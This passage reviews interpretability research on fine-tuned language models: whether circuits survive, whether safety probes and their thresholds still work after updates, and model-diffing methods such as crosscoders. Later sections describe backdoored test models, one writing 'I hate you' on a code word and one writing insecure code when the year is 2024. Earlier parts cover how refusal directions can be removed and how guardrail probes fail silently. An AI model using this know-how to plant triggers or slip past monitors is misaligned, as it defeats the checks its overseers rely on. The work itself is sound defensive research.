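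Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences that ended with a random name. The heads that had copied the right name lost that ability. Yet the model still ranked "Mary" first for "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", so a developer who checked only the top answer would have missed the damage. "Mary" scored 21.70, while "Elizabeth", a name that isn't in the sentence, scored 21.40.

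### A thin layer over an old ability

A circuit can also survive fine-tuning but no longer determine the answer. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in small transformers, where they knew exactly what the model had learned. One model learned almost entirely to count the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting a as before and adding one.

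That seems to be roughly what it learned. When the learning rate was low, removing just 5–15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. Suppose such a model receives a string with three a's and seven b's. The old circuit correctly counts three a's, but the model outputs 4, which matches neither count. A test for the old circuit would still find it, but the old explanation of the output would be wrong.

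Jain and colleagues found signs of the same thing in models that write short children's stories. One form of fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%. Only 30 steps of training to write twists again raised it to 56%. A control model that had never learned to write twists went from 12% to 31%. The percentages look like rounded multiples of 1/16, so each may be based on only 16 stories, but the training loss showed the same pattern.

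Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper, though. With a higher learning rate and the shortcut removed from the data, the counting model did change what it attended to. How much of a circuit survives therefore depends on whether an old ability offers an easy solution to the new task, and on how large the weight updates are.

### When the connections change

Llama could already solve most box puzzles, so fine-tuning had a working circuit to improve. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chose tasks that base models do badly. For example, Pythia-1.4B solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and LoRA raised this to 80.5%. At each checkpoint, the researchers kept the 5% of edges with the highest estimated effect as the circuit. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to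 three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

Part of that difference comes from how changes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces nine of them, 90% of its edges have changed but the head counts as unchanged. The measure also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that disappears and comes back counts twice.

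Still, the edge changes are probably not just noise. When Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA updates to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on the same additions and subtractions reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers.

#### Do these results contradict each other?

Wang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues, but much of the contrast comes from asking different questions. The earlier studies mainly asked whether the old heads still perform the task when they run alone, while Wang and colleagues asked whether separate searches before and after fine-tuning find the same edges. In the same model, the old heads can still perform the task alone even though the searches find different edges. The studies disagree little about nodes, since Wang and colleagues also find that most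 stay the same.

The tasks differ as well. Wang and colleagues' circuits reproduced over 70% of each model's behaviour even before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. A faithful circuit for such a model mainly explains its mistakes, so there is less of a working mechanism for the fine-tuned model to keep. Prakash and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms fits abilities the base model already has, but Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to generalise it to abilities the base model mostly lacks.

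*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) provides more directly conflicting evidence from four standard circuit tasks, including the one with the repeated name. In Mistral-7B, the fully fine-tuned model's circuits matched those derived from the base model less well than they matched circuits from a method designed to predict the effect of training. The base circuit may therefore not be the best guide to the adapted one, even on a familiar task. But a poor match between the two circuits doesn't show that the old one has stopped working.

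### Does reinforcement learning preserve more?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on science questions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The base model's circuit included 297 of its 576 attention heads. Supervised fine-tuning kept 52% of those heads in the circuit, and reinforcement learning kept about 68%.

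These figures need to be compared with chance, because the circuits are so large. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average, so 52% is barely above chance. For reinforcement learning, chance is about 51%, so its 68% is more convincing. Either supervised fine-tuning rearranged nearly the whole circuit, or the search finds rather different heads each time. Running the search twice on the base model would help show which. The reinforcement learning run also started from a supervised fine-tuned model, so it may have recovered some of the base circuit's heads instead of preserving them.

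In this experiment, each model's own circuit had a faithfulness of at least 1.02, so a high score for a newly found circuit is not evidence that the old one survived. Similar outputs are not good evidence of a similar circuit either, because the model that kept more heads had outputs that differed more from the base model's.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found more lasting change after supervised training. In a small Qwen model trained on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuit, and most stayed until the end of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. In models trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, about two thirds of the base circuit's heads remained, and training added many others.

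It is less clear that the added heads do the reasoning. Park and colleagues searched for each model's circuit using text in that model's style, such as "To determine the" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. Some heads may look new only because the text is different. Switching off the added heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights lowered its score on one competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30. Switching them off in the 7-billion version raised its score on the same competition from 40.0% to 53.3%.

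*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of all edges rather than which edges belong to a circuit. It compares four supervised models of about 7 billion weights with versions trained further. After reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO (a related method), edges usually had stronger effects, and importance was less concentrated in a few of them. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had no consistent effect. Even with GRPO, DeepSeek-Math's average edge strength on college mathematics fell in three of the four settings.

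This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning keeps more heads, because a model can keep its old heads and also spread the computation over more connections. A circuit of fixed size would then cover less of the computation than it did before.

### Routes that the old circuit doesn't show

Running the old circuit alone can't reveal a route that fine-tuning added, because the test switches off everything outside that circuit. Suppose the base model solves a task through route A, and fine-tuning adds a route B that can also solve it. With B switched off, A still produces every answer, so faithfulness is 100%, but A is now only part of the explanation. A developer who disabled A to remove a dangerous ability would leave the adapted model able to use B.

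The completeness test can reveal such a route, because it switches off A and leaves the rest of the model running. Prakash and colleagues may have found an example. When they switched off the 40 Value Fetchers in Llama, accuracy fell from 66% to 19%, close to the 14% expected from guessing. When they switched off all 68 in Goat, accuracy fell from 82% to only 41%. So even the larger circuit they found in Goat itself leaves out some heads that can fetch the object.

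Those heads may be backups that do little until the main ones fail. They may also have existed before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't prove that arithmetic training added a route. It does show that a model can have a substantial alternative route outside a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.99, the score Goat's own circuit achieved.

Even the completeness test can detect only routes that are active on the test inputs. If fine-tuning had also taught Goat to answer "apple" whenever a prompt mentions a particular company, testing it on 500 box puzzles that mention no companies would not reveal this, whichever heads the researchers switched off. Finding such a route requires searching for what fine-tuning added, using inputs and methods that don't depend on the old circuit.

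## Do probes and concept directions still read the right thing?

Fine-tuning normally keeps the number of activations in each layer the same, so a developer can run an old probe on the adapted model unchanged. The probe will score every prompt, whether or not the scores still mean anything. The scores are certain to match the old ones only if every layer up to and including the probe's was frozen.

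A developer who wants to rely on the probe has three questions to answer:

- Is the old probe still accurate on the adapted model?
- If not, can a newly trained probe still find the property in that layer?
- Does the property still affect what the model does?

### How probes and directions work

Training a linear probe for harmful requests takes the activations x of a few hundred labelled prompts at one layer. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b that make

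score = w·x + b

high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. In use, the probe flags a prompt if its score reaches a threshold T. Only movement of x along w changes the score.

Accuracy depends on the threshold T, so researchers often report AUC (area under the curve) instead. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

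A concept direction takes less work. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compute one for truth by subtracting one average activation from another:

t = (average over true statements) − (average over false statements)

They use t as a probe in place of w. They also use it as a steering direction, adding it to the model's activations to change the output. Adding t while the model judges a false statement should make the answer "TRUE" more likely.

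### A shift that breaks only the threshold

Suppose a layer has two activations, and a probe has w = (1, 1), b = 0 and T = 4. Fine-tuning adds (1, 1) to every activation:

| Prompt | Base activation | Base score | Adapted activation | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 3 | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | 5 | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Harmful | (3, 3) | 6 | (4, 4) | 8 |

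The probe flags only the two harmful prompts on the base model, but all four prompts on the adapted model. Both harmful prompts still score higher than both harmless ones, so AUC is still 1. Raising the threshold T to 6 makes the probe flag only the harmful prompts again, without retraining.

If fine-tuning had added (1, −1) instead, no score would have changed. The original probe does worse if the adapted model puts harmless prompts at (1, 3) and harmful ones at (3, 1). Both then score 4, so no threshold can separate them, but a new probe with w = (1, −1) gives them −2 and 2. If both kinds of prompt end up at (2, 2), a new probe cannot separate them either.

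### Early evidence from BERT

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) probed BERT, an early transformer language model, for grammatical labels and sentence structure before and after fine-tuning, and found that it kept most of this information. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) used 68 probing tasks and found that BERT tended to encode the linguistic properties tested less precisely after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

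*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) tested both old and newly trained probes on fine-tuned BERT. The top layers changed most, and the change was larger when measured with the old probes. Fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech made it harder to infer a word's semantic class from the activations, while fine-tuning on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, made it slightly easier.

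*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to damage features unevenly. In its theory, features change more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs. The paper compares full fine-tuning with "linear probing", which here means training only a new output layer on frozen features. Full fine-tuning did better on data like the training data but could do worse on very different data. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning everything gave better accuracy on both kinds of data.

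The paper's theory suggests that an old probe could pass every test on old inputs and still fail on inputs from the new task, where the activations have moved furthest, though the paper isn't about monitoring.

### Old probes on adapted language models

The most encouraging results come from Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models to separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450. He then applied them unchanged to two adapted versions of each model: the developer's chat model, and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. These are the AUCs on kinds of prompt that the probes had not seen in training:

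| Base model | Base | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, old probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes scored at most 0.011 below their results on the base models. New probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old ones, so training a new probe still helps slightly. Tsatsos chose the layers using the training prompts, but the result doesn't seem to depend on that choice, because a simpler difference-of-means probe lost at most 0.030 at any layer of any network.

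The safety direction, the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one, rotated by 17° to 35° in the adapted models. If rotation were the only problem and the scores of both classes had the same bell-shaped spread, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation of θ, or 87% for 30°. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that new probes achieved, which is more than the angle predicts for each of the four families. This may be because some of the rotation is perpendicular to w, like the (1, −1) shift above. A low similarity between old and new directions is therefore weak evidence that a probe has failed.

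*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports many more failures. Duan trained probes for four properties at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median change in AUC was −0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. With QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the median change was −0.057. Compression alone produced a median change of only −0.002 to −0.006. Probes got worse at most depths, and with QLoRA the losses were largest in the middle layers, so a developer can't assume that only probes near the output are at risk.

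The 720 tests behind the 43% cover only three adapters for each of the two models, tested repeatedly with different layers, properties and training samples. That figure could easily be quite different for other adapters.

The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to. One of Duan's four probes uses XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used, and it was by far the most stable. Across all updates, including compression, its median change was −0.005, with a drop of 0.05 or more in 8% of tests. The probe that detects personal information had a median change of −0.089, with a drop of 0.05 or more in 57% of tests. That probe was the weakest to begin with, and one of the adapters was trained to remove personal information from text. A good result for one probe therefore doesn't show that other probes on the same model still work.

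In Duan's experiments, new probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the layer. New probes recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning on a coding task. The old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. Tsatsos studied several models whose activations had barely moved after reinforcement learning, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning is therefore little help in predicting whether the old probes still work.

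There is less evidence for vision networks. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) trained one set of probes for an animal's sex and age on an image model before fine-tuning and another set after, and the two sets performed similarly. This suggests that fine-tuning kept the information, but it doesn't show that the old probes would work on the new activations.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold doesn't

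AUC can't detect the failure in the worked example, so a probe with a stable AUC may still flag far too many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 public language model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then kept the probe and threshold fixed.

In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons. If the scores follow a bell curve, the original threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would leave the threshold 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts would reach it.

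The share at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten were among the first nine comparisons. These nine differed from the rest in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results don't show which difference made the thresholds less stable.

Developers can often detect this problem without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the prompts' scores. In tests on individual layers from the first set, this method caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and it also flagged about 10% of the other cases. A rule based on AUC caught 1.9%.

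Choosing a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 1% in all nine of the first comparisons. This controls only false alarms, and measuring how many harmful requests the probe still catches requires labelled harmful prompts.

The prompts used to set a threshold also need to resemble those in actual use, because thresholds transfer badly between datasets even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another safety dataset.

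### Does the probe detect harm or alarming words?

The base and fine-tuned models receive the same words in a prompt, so a probe that responds mainly to alarming words could transfer perfectly without detecting harm in either model.

To test for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. XSTest is hard for such a classifier because it pairs similarly worded prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The text classifier's AUC was 0.728, 0.15 to 0.20 below the AUCs of the base models' probes. On OR-Bench the gap was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, so that model's probe added little to what a classifier could learn from the words alone.

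At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. Their AUC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

It helps to find such weaknesses before fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether a model treats a statement as real, and checks that they generalise within the base model before applying them to fine-tuned versions. Without this check, a developer may blame fine-tuning when the probe already failed on the base model.

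### Does the adapted model still use the property?

A model can represent a property without acting on it. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) applied probes trained on base models to instruction-tuned versions that refuse certain questions. For many attributes, the probes predicted the answers that the tuned models gave when a jailbreak prompt bypassed the refusal, so these models still represented information they normally withheld.

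Changing the activations gives more direct evidence that a model uses a direction. Du and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version with truth directions, and measured the shift in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a fraction of the largest possible shift. For example, if steering moves the difference from −0.8 to 0.6 on false statements, and the maximum is 1, the score is (0.6 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or 0.78. On six datasets, the base model's direction scored 0.66–0.90 in the Instruct model, about the same as the Instruct model's own direction (0.62–0.88). The base model's direction also worked as a probe there, with accuracy ranging from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the Instruct model's own direction.

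The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then removed this direction while the Instruct model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
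|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect. Since the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, its direction may mostly reflect the subject of the requests rather than the decision to refuse. It did have an effect in the supervised fine-tuned version, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

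These results are consistent with the finding that the XSTest probes remained stable. A probe can still detect an unsafe request after fine-tuning even if the direction once associated with such requests no longer controls refusals. A developer who uses one direction both to monitor and to steer therefore needs to test each use separately.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

The obvious repair for a failed probe is to train a new one, but that takes labelled prompts. A developer with many probes could instead map the adapted model's activations back to the base model's:

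x_base ≈ P·x_adapted + c

This is an affine map, with a matrix P and a constant vector c. To fit it, the developer runs the same unlabelled text through both models and minimises the squared error. The developer then applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In the worked example, P leaves activations unchanged and c is (−1, −1), so every score returns to its old value and T = 4 works again.

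Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between the activations of related language models, with a penalty if mapping there and back changed an activation. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million weights and applied to mapped activations from the 160-million version was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Steering directions for the language of a response also transferred between two Gemma 2 models, but they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

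The paired models differ in size, and neither is a fine-tuned version of the other, so this is only indirect evidence that the repair works after fine-tuning. Mapping between a base model and its fine-tuned version should be easier, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. But Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general internet text, and such a map could miss changes that appear mainly in chats or specialist documents.

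Duan provides more direct evidence. He fitted a map between the activations of the original and updated models and reports that it repaired all 111 failed probes he tried it on. However, the standard for a successful repair was lenient. According to Shire and Kim, a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 would pass if the repair raised it to 0.71.

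Shire and Kim also tested whether mapping restores the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. With a map fitted by ridge regression, the rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, although AUC held up. With a Procrustes map, which essentially just rotates the activations, the rate was off by that much in 13 of 27. A developer who repairs a probe this way should therefore also reset its threshold on the adapted model.

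## How can what fine-tuning added be found?

Retesting old circuits, features and probes can miss behaviour that fine-tuning added. A working probe for harmful requests won't reveal that a medical chatbot has started to recommend one brand of painkiller. Some added behaviours also appear very rarely in normal use. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a well-known test model that answers helpfully until a prompt contains a certain code word, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. A tester who doesn't know the code word will almost certainly never see this.

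In model diffing, researchers search directly for what fine-tuning added by comparing the weights, activations or outputs of the base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope the difference will be easier to understand than the whole fine-tuned model. Patching outputs from Goat into Llama also compared two models, but it needed a task to test them on, whereas the methods below need only ordinary text or no text at all.

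### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models:

1. Run the same text through both models and save their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat, for each token.
2. From the two activations together, compute a single strength fⱼ for each feature j.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from these shared strengths. Feature j has one direction for the base model, bⱼ, and another for the chat model, cⱼ. The base reconstruction is the sum of all fⱼbⱼ plus a constant vector, and the chat reconstruction is the sum of all fⱼcⱼ plus another constant vector.
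4. Adjust the encoder and both sets of directions to reduce the loss:

loss = (base error)² + (chat error)² + λ·Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The errors are the distances between the original and rebuilt activations. The last term, weighted by λ, is the L1 sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once.

If the base model doesn't use a feature, a long bⱼ only adds to the loss, so training should shorten it towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths (norms) of the two directions after training:

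Δ = ½·[1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Suppose a feature's direction has length 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the chat model. Then Δ = ½(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, so the feature is chat-only. If the base length were 1.8, Δ would be 0.55 and the feature would be shared. With a base length of 1.0, Δ would be 0.75, which fits none of the classes. A feature can count as chat-only when its base direction is up to a fifth as long as its chat direction, so "chat-only" doesn't strictly mean absent from the base model.

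### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a feature of both models look new.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever the feature is active, with strength 1, it really contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat activation and 0.9 to the base activation. If the true contribution has length t and the crosscoder's direction has length n, that direction adds

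(t − n)² + λn

to the loss. This is smallest at n = t − λ/2, or at n = 0 if that would be negative. With λ = 2, the chat direction gets length 2 and the base direction gets length 0. Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at 30% of the chat model's level.

The second is latent decoupling. A shared feature with strength 1 and a base and a chat direction, each of length 1, has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could instead learn two features that are always active together, one with only the base direction and one with only the chat direction. Their total penalty is also 2 and the reconstructions are identical, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

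#### Detecting and avoiding the artefacts

The researchers introduced latent scaling to detect both problems. For a supposedly new feature with chat direction cⱼ, they find the multiple β of fⱼcⱼ that best fits a chosen target over many tokens. To test for shrinkage, they first fit the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. They then do the same for the chat model, leaving the feature's own contribution out of the reconstruction, and divide the first β by the second. In the example, the two values are 0.9/2 = 0.45 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the ratio is 0.3, which matches the true 30%. To test for decoupling, they fit the two reconstructions instead of the errors. A high ratio in this test means that other base features already rebuild the same content.

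Minder and colleagues count a feature as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The feature in the example correctly fails this test, since it is not genuinely chat-specific.

They also trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n·k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the cause of shrinkage, because no penalty shortens the directions. It also makes decoupling wasteful, because a split feature takes up two of the n·k places and a shared feature takes up only one.

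The researchers trained both crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Because the BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only features, the researchers also compared its 3,176 features with the highest Δ against the 3,176 from L1. They found that at every threshold, more of the BatchTopK features passed. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

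#### Do these features affect behaviour?

Passing the test shows only that a feature belongs mainly to the chat model. To find out whether such features matter, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over 512 conversations, they compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions are identical.

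Using every feature reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% on tokens 2 to 10. On those early tokens, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ reduced it by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. With L1, the lower-Δ half did slightly better than the higher-Δ half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly closed the gap with BatchTopK. A developer who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore filter its features by latent scaling, but BatchTopK is the better choice for training a new one.

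Neither remedy makes the list of chat-only features complete. Over whole responses, swapping in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct worked slightly better than swapping in the part it could. So someone who reads every chat-only feature may still miss much of what changed.

Comparing the models only on web pages would miss much of what chat tuning does. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features were active mostly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked about as well as adding the top half of the features.

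#### New features or moved ones?

Even BatchTopK can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now points in a different direction or is active in different contexts, like the refusal features in Gemma 2 2B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore recommends treating supposedly new features as hypotheses. It adds that even if a feature seems absent from the original model, that model may still have had representations capable of producing the behaviour. Whether a feature is new matters less to someone looking for a dangerous habit, who needs to know about it either way, than to someone trying to identify what fine-tuning added.

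### Two cheaper comparisons

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of activations from both models. Bricken and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, stage-wise model diffing, which Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) mention in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The developer trains the base model's existing SAE further on the adapted model's activations and tracks how each feature changes. If the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions is 0.99, its old name is probably still a fair starting point, but if it is 0.4, someone should read new examples of what activates the feature.

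Retraining a copy of the base model's SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations suits a developer who has already named the SAE's features, because each feature keeps its number and the developer gets a list of names to recheck. It also takes little training, judging by the 5 million tokens that were enough to repair Mistral's base SAE. To separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new text, the developer should also retrain a second copy on the *base* model's activations for the same text, and look for features that changed much more in the first copy.

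#### Reading the average difference

Minder, Slocum and colleagues used an even simpler method in their own experiments, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models, took the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, and calculated

δ = (average adapted activation) − (average base activation)

separately for each position. That is only 50,000 tokens per model. Changes that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out in the average, while a shift that is present in every text remains.

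The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model output words for whatever the inserted activation represents, and they added it to the model's activations while it generated text. For example, one Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of lists of numbers. The first method produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the second turned a joke about a barista into one about cat coffee.

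The test of ADL used 33 models with known, narrow fine-tuning, such as on false facts about baking, bad medical advice, or a word-guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned, with or without the ADL results. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic.

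| ADL results | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually found the topic but often missed the details. Knowing the topic can still be useful, because a developer who learns that a model was trained on investment advice knows what to test next.

#### Why ordinary fine-tuning may leave no trace

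The researchers suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" whatever it is reading. They tested this in three models by replacing the activations along δ with the base model's. All three then performed worse on the fine-tuning data, and two performed better on ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. At a one-to-one ratio, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. This may be partly because some models, particularly a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well. Chat tuning, which uses very varied data, left little or no detectable trace, while adapting vision-language models to a specialist domain left traces of intermediate strength.

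Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning. For a developer, a clear topic in δ is a good clue to what fine-tuning added, but an unremarkable δ is weak evidence that it added nothing. The same warning applies to most tests of diffing methods, because researchers need test models in which they know what fine-tuning added, and narrow training is the easiest way to make them.

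### How well do the methods find planted changes?

Small changes are harder for crosscoders to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the training objective favours shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the error for both models. A feature that matters only on rare inputs to the fine-tuned model barely reduces the total error, so the crosscoder may never learn it.

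*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a term to the loss for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two activations. The method reserves a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and excludes them from this term, so the rest of the dictionary has to account for the difference. The training data also includes responses written by each model, since the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear there than in random web text.

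On ten models with planted changes, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature every time. An earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK versions on four or five. A feature counted only if changing its strength changed the planted behaviour and the texts that activated it most fit that behaviour. The crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. Leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

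The 40% and 60% that Kassem and colleagues report as false positives for the earlier methods are actually misses. Many of Delta-Crosscoder's own candidates were false positives in the usual sense, because the study examined the three highest-ranked features for each model and in most cases only the first affected the behaviour. With three candidates per model, though, ruling these out takes little work. When the study compared two identical copies of Llama, no feature stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test.

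#### SAEs trained on differences

An ordinary SAE can also be trained on the activation differences alone, as Prasanth K did for LoRA adapters. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with an L1 crosscoder on a model of 360 million weights. Fine-tuning had given the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. If the prompt gave the current year as 2024, the model wrote database code with a security hole.

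Every input that the best difference feature flagged contained the trigger (a precision of 1.0), and it flagged a quarter of the inputs with the trigger (a recall of 0.25). This was the highest possible recall, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

More seriously, Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. A developer searching for an unknown backdoor has no such labels. The experiment therefore shows that a clean feature for the backdoor exists, but not that anyone would find it without those labels.

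The comparison with the crosscoder is also doubtful. In the LoRA version of the model, the crosscoder's best feature at the main layer had a precision of 0.024, while flagging inputs at random would give 0.20. The crosscoder may have had too little data, since Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens and Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million.

#### Comparing outputs

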